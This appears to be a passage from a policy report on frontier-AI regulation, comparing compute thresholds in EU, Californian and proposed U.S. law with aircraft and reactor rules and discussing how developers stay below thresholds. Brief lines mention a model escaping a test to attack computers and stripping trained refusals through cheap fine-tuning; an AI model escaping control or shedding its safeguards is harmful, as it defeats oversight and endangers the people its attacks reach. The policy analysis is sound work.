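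A model that stayed within its limits could get more freedom in steps, much as an experimental aircraft may eventually fly outside its test area. It might first do limited work inside the company that developed it and then be released to a few outside users. Success at one step would be only partial evidence that the model was ready for the next, because a model without internet access, for example, has had no chance to misuse it.

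Research reactor licensing could be a less burdensome model. The NRC licenses the facility, and the operator can then run many experiments within the licence's conditions. An AI regulator could similarly approve a secure testing environment once and review individual tests only if they went beyond the approved limits.

### Cost, research freedom and enforcement

Delay would be one of the main drawbacks. If internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, a 30-day review of a finished model would use up half of that lead. The regulator could avoid most of the delay by examining the testing plan while the company was still training the model. Carpenter and Ezell expect smaller organizations to struggle more with demanding compliance work. A requirement based on dangerous abilities would exempt most of them, and a shared laboratory could give the rest a secure place to test.

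Researchers have a stronger objection if the permission covers too much. Some safety experiments require models that behave badly, and university groups need to try new ideas quickly. Restricting work on models that are no more dangerous than those anyone can download would reduce risk very little, so that work should stay exempt. Work on the most capable models should not be exempt, just as even a university needs a licence to run a reactor. Independent researchers would also need a way onto the access list, because otherwise the company would decide who could look for its mistakes.

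Enforcement is the most serious problem. Customers and journalists can examine a released model, but they can't see one a company uses only internally. Cloud companies might detect a very large training run, but they would have more trouble recognizing a dangerous test, which can use far less computation. Registration, unannounced inspections and whistleblower protections would help, but mainly with companies the regulator already knew about.

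Companies could also move their experiments abroad. Carpenter and Ezell observe that European drug regulation became stricter over time and closer to the American system, so competition between countries doesn't always weaken rules. But a foreign drug company has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell a drug in the United States. A model that escapes from a test in another country can attack American computers even if its developer never offers it for sale in the United States.

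## What happens near a threshold, and who can move it?

Moving an experiment abroad is a drastic way to escape a rule. Companies more often adjust their products to stay just inside the easier tier, as aircraft manufacturers have done for decades.

In the 1970s the Texas company Swearingen sold a 19-seat airplane, the Metro II, with a maximum takeoff weight of 12,500 pounds. American rules capped "small" airplanes at that weight, and heavier ones had to meet the transport category standards. In 1979 the FAA began to let small-airplane designs exceed the limit if they met extra requirements. Swearingen soon offered a longer-winged version at 14,500 pounds, which suggests that the rule had kept the weight down.

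The FAA made this route permanent in 1987, when it created the commuter category in Part 23. The category covered propeller airplanes with two or more engines, at most 19 passenger seats and a takeoff weight of up to 19,000 pounds. Amendment 23-64 later abolished the category but kept both numbers as the upper limits of Part 23. Pilots still need a separate qualification for each type of airplane above 12,500 pounds. Beechcraft's King Air 200, a popular business turboprop, has a maximum weight of exactly 12,500 pounds.

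Designs also cluster at 19 seats. An airline needs a flight attendant on any airplane with 20 or more passenger seats, so adding a twentieth seat means paying a flight attendant's salary. The Metro, the Beech 1900 and the British Jetstream 31 all had 19 seats.

### The 1995 commuter rule

Until the mid-1990s, a carrier could fly scheduled passengers under Part 135 in airplanes with up to 30 seats. After a series of fatal commuter accidents, the FAA issued a rule in December 1995 that put scheduled flights in airplanes with 10 to 30 seats under Part 121, the airline rules. Carriers had 15 months to make most of the changes.

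The rule raised the cost of flying a 19-seat airplane on a schedule, but not the cost of flying a nine-seat propeller airplane, which could stay under Part 135. Beechcraft stopped building its 19-seat model, the 1900, in 2002. Airlines were also switching to regional jets by then, so the rule does not fully explain the decision.

In 2014 Great Lakes Airlines took ten of the 19 seats out of some of its Beech 1900s so it could fly them under Part 135. Since 2013, copilots at Part 121 airlines had generally needed 1,500 hours of experience, and Great Lakes couldn't hire enough who qualified. Part 135 allowed less experienced copilots in the same airplane. The change reduced the number of passengers a crash could kill from 19 to nine, but each passenger lost some protection.

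JSX, a Dallas company, flies Embraer jets with 30 seats, fewer than Embraer designed them to hold, and sells individual seats at published times. It can do this under Part 135 because federal rules treat flights organized as "public charters" as unscheduled. In 2024 the FAA announced plans to propose ending that treatment. The company meets the seat limit, and the dispute is over whether its flights are really charters.

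### The light-sport weight limit

Under the FAA's 2004 rules, a light-sport airplane could have two seats and weigh at most 1,320 pounds, or 1,430 if it operated from water. The weight limit was meant to keep these airplanes simple, but safety equipment counted against it. Suppose an airplane weighs 850 pounds empty and carries two 180-pound people. Under the 1,320-pound limit, that leaves 110 pounds for fuel, or about 18 gallons. A 35-pound parachute for the whole airplane would use up almost a third of that. A stronger cabin or sturdier landing gear would also reduce the fuel the airplane could carry.

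The FAA removed the weight limit for light-sport airplanes in its 2025 rule, Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC). These airplanes may now have four seats, and the main limit is a stalling speed of 61 knots in the landing configuration. The stalling speed is the slowest speed at which the wings can hold the airplane up, so it largely determines how fast the airplane is moving when it touches down, or when it hits the ground in a forced landing.

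Designers can still change an airplane to get below the new limit. For example, larger flaps might lower its stalling speed from 65 knots to 61. That would reduce the energy of a touchdown at stalling speed by about 12 percent, because energy rises with the square of speed. Leaving out a parachute to meet the old limit, by contrast, made the airplane less safe. Stalling speed is an imperfect measure, since a heavier airplane hits harder at the same speed, but meeting this limit usually makes the people aboard safer.

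### Ways under a compute threshold

AI developers can stay below a regulatory threshold more easily than aircraft designers, because they can reduce a model's training compute while keeping much of its ability. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques for doing this, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos. Developers can fine-tune a smaller model, which means training it further, usually on more specialized data. They can also reuse parts of existing models, add parameters to a trained model and continue training it, or let the finished model do more computation for each answer.

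Distillation is harder for a law to count. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including a trillion written by a 405-billion-parameter model. By the usual formula, the training takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the larger model's tokens took about 8 × 10²³ more, and the total, 7.1 × 10²⁴, is still below the EU's threshold. The law could cover this model by also counting the compute used to train the larger one, but it would then also cover many university projects that train models on a commercial model's answers.

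Splitting a training run between two data centers doesn't change the model's total compute, so it keeps the model under a threshold only if the developer hides part of the work. A developer can lower the count for each model by dividing the abilities among several models. For example, it could train twelve specialized models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and have them work together. Their combined training would use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but no single model would reach 10²⁵.

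Honest developers can also disagree about the count. The European Commission (2025) describes two approaches in its guidelines, one based on a model's architecture and the other on the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of processors by the running time, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An H100 has a rated speed of roughly 990 trillion operations per second. Running 4,000 of them for 60 days produces about 8 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent of that speed and more than 10²⁵ at 50 percent.

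Outsiders are even less certain how much compute a model used. When a company publishes too little about a language model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from test scores. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B and 2 × 10²⁵ for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Both had actually used less than 10²⁵, so a regulator relying on these estimates would have put them in the wrong tier.

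Regulators rely on developers' own figures and, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, have no independent technical means of checking that developers disclose every relevant run. Biden's 2023 order, which is no longer in force, came closest to providing one, because it also required reports on large computing clusters. One of its criteria was a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days at full speed. Cluster reports would have shown who was able to cross the threshold, though not who had done so.

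There is little evidence that developers have limited their models to avoid a rule. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, includes six with estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵. But developers trained most of these before the EU's duties took effect in August 2025, and the list excludes models below the threshold, so it can't show whether any cluster just under it.

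### Counting later changes to a model

Thousands of companies adapt other developers' models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company becomes a provider, responsible for the result under EU rules, only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to the law firm Freshfields.

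Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), from another law firm, adds that the test applies only to these "downstream" companies. When the original developer trains its model further, before or after release, the law treats the result as the same model, so the developer can't restart the count by issuing a new version. A downstream company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification.

The one-third test protects small companies well, because ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the original compute. But the test is a poor measure of danger, because a company could strip out a model's trained refusals with very little fine-tuning and stay far below the limit. The limit also rises with the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify that model without becoming a provider under this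 test, while another that used the same amount to train a new model would enter the systemic-risk tier.

The fallback figures also produce an odd result. If a model was trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a company that knows this figure can use up to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before becoming a provider. A company that can't estimate it can use only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fortieth as much.

The FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would instead add up the compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that a developer applies to an earlier model. This would prevent the simplest way of avoiding the threshold, which is to stop the first run just below 10²⁶ and continue under another name. The text doesn't mention the compute used to train a model whose outputs serve as training data, so developers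 could still use distillation to stay below the threshold.

The bill's definition could also be too broad. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it for an afternoon. The combined training and fine-tuning compute exceeds the threshold, and the bill defines a frontier developer as one that has "trained" such a model. If fine-tuning counts as training, the start-up would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications, which might exclude minor work. The start-up's status would be clearer under the EU's test.

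### How many models are above each line?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, estimates how many models each threshold would cover by the end of 2028. It starts with the total computation the world would devote to AI. One source suggested that this would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, and another suggested 6.3. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a median of about 4.1 a year.

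They then assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. To divide this among models of different sizes, they extended the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They drew random models of each size until they had used up the available compute, then counted the models above each threshold.

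Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar projection from investment, hardware prices and the number of notable models released each year. The table compares both projections with the counts available in 2025. The Kumar and Manning ranges are 90 percent intervals, and the Epoch AI ranges come from its conservative and aggressive scenarios.

| Count or forecast | Date | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
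|---|---|---|---|
| Count cited by Kumar and Manning | April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI's list | Mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | 2 with numerical estimates |
| Epoch AI's projection | Start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning's forecast | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI's projection | Start of 2030 | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

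The two forecasts are compatible. If Epoch AI's median grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would reach about 120 at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. But both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

The counts are too old and incomplete to show whether the forecasts are proving accurate. The newest models on Epoch AI's list date from mid-2025. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and it gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of those eight could be above 10²⁶.

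The data behind the forecasts also omit models without published estimates. The charts in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* include only models with figures to plot. For 2023, Epoch AI knew of 70 notable base models but had compute figures for only 44. The database also leaves out unannounced models, which matters for laws that cover internal use. Kumar and Manning treat their median as closer to a lower bound because the database includes only notable models, such as widely cited or expensive ones.

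Even a complete count of models wouldn't equal the number the law covers. Kumar and Manning note that the EU wouldn't regulate a model available only in China, for example, and might not count some video generators as general-purpose. But companies that substantially modify a model could add to the total.

The number of newly covered models rises each year under a fixed threshold because at first only the year's largest training run crosses it, but a few years later many runs a tenth the size of that year's largest do too. Kumar and Manning therefore also tested a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for that threshold was steady, at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028.

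A moving line would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but it can drop a model from the tier even though the model's capabilities haven't changed. Before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Llama 3.1 405B would have been well inside the tier. Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its release would have moved the line to a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10²⁵, and dropped Llama from the tier.

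### Who may change the number?

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the European Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation it can adopt without a new law. It consults experts from the member states and sends the act to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by three more.

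*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) praises this arrangement because regulators need to revise thresholds quickly. The Commission has not yet used its power to change the compute threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the article contains no formula for adjusting the number automatically.

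The one-third test and the 10²³ figure are easier to change because they appear only in the Commission's guidelines, which the Commission can revise itself. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company that relies on them has less protection than one that relies on the Act.

Only a new statute can change the main definitions in California's SB 53, though the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year from 2027. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the threshold by regulation. New York and Illinois have also written their thresholds into statute, so changing them ordinarily takes another law. Legislatures can act quickly, however. California enacted a replacement for SB 1047 a year after the veto, and Lau and colleagues think that after the November elections states may move faster than Congress on technology.

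Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. The office would have to review them at least every two years and publish its reasons. A change would go through the usual American procedure of public notice and comment, and take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

| Threshold | Who can change it | Procedure | Direction |
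|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | Up or down |
| EU, one-third test and 10²³ FLOP | European Commission | New guidelines | Up or down |
| California, 10²⁶ operations | Legislature | New statute, with yearly advice from a state department | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act, 10²⁶ operations | Under Secretary of Commerce | Regulation after public comment | Up only |
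| FRONTIER Act, 10²⁶ operations | Congress | New statute | Up or down |

The rule that thresholds can only be raised conflicts with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary must aim for thresholds that cover models presenting catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking "algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. The Under Secretary could acknowledge this in a published review but could not lower the threshold.

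### Years of rulemaking

Three of the older regulators' recent revisions give an idea of how long it takes to replace a sorting measure.

| Rule | Proposed | Final | In force | Years from proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment 23-64, small airplanes | March 2016 | December 2016 | August 2017 | 1.5 |
| MOSAIC, light-sport aircraft | July 2023 | July 2025 | July 2026 for the aircraft rules | 3 |
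| NRC rule on non-power reactors | March 2017 | December 2024 | January 2025 | 8 |

Counting from the proposal date makes Amendment 23-64 look faster than it was, because the study behind it began in 2008. The light-sport weight limit lasted almost 22 years. The delay cost manufacturers money and kept some useful equipment out of their airplanes, but the limit remained meaningful because an airplane's weight meant much the same at the end of that period as at the beginning.

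If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of about 5 in a year and a half, 27 in three years and several thousand in eight. Nobody can be confident that the trend will last eight years, but even a year and a half would leave a compute threshold badly out of date.

These rules did far more than change one number. Amendment 23-64, for example, rewrote a whole set of design standards. A regulator could revise a compute threshold with much less work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a change could still take two and a half years, not counting public comment, if the Under Secretary used the full two years between reviews and then had to wait 180 days. The compute needed for a given capability would fall about 16-fold in that time.

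### Speed, certainty and the purpose of the line

Legislators who want a regulator to move faster have to decide what the threshold should hold constant. To keep covering about the same number of leading models, it has to rise roughly as fast as the largest training runs grow, by a factor of four or five a year. To keep covering models with the same dangerous ability, it has to fall by a factor of about three a year. Over two years, a 10²⁵ threshold would rise to about 2 × 10²⁶ under the first policy and fall to about 10²⁴ under the second.

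The AI Act leans toward keeping pace with the leading models, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The FRONTIER Act's criteria are based on danger, but its procedure only allows the threshold to be raised. Choosing between keeping pace with the leading models and targeting danger is a political decision that belongs in the statute. Measuring how fast training runs grow or algorithms improve is then technical work, which an agency can do more quickly than a legislature.

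Developers have a fair claim to predictability. A company that plans a run at 8 × 10²⁵ operations hires staff and signs contracts expecting that American frontier laws won't apply. If an agency lowered the threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ halfway through the run, the company would need reports and incident procedures it hadn't prepared. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay would prevent that in most cases, since a run like Meta's takes about 69 days. The delay also has a drawback, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 1.7 in 180 days.

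A fixed formula would be even more predictable, but it would depend on a rate that researchers can't agree on. After two years, a formula that assumed a threefold annual fall would reduce a 10²⁵ threshold to 1.1 × 10²⁴, while one that assumed a tenfold fall would reduce it to 10²³. The lower threshold would bring in hundreds of models, as Epoch AI counted at least 324 above 10²³ in 2025.

There are also good reasons to limit an agency's discretion. An official who can lower the threshold can impose duties on companies that Congress never considered. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this by letting the Under Secretary only raise the threshold, so a small developer could be sure that only a vote in Congress would bring it under the law. But that power can only be used to deregulate, and because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, an administration hostile to the law could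 use it to exempt all but a few models. The main restraints would be the bill's criteria and a court challenge.

The European Commission can also place an individual model that falls below the line in the systemic-risk tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The FAA's special conditions for unusual designs work similarly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the Commission's power with the American bills, which rely on higher compute thresholds together with cost or revenue tests.

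Designating a single model is faster than changing the threshold and doesn't affect hundreds of harmless models. It is less predictable for the developer, who could stay below every published threshold and still end up in the higher tier. It also works only if the Commission learns about the model in time, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission.
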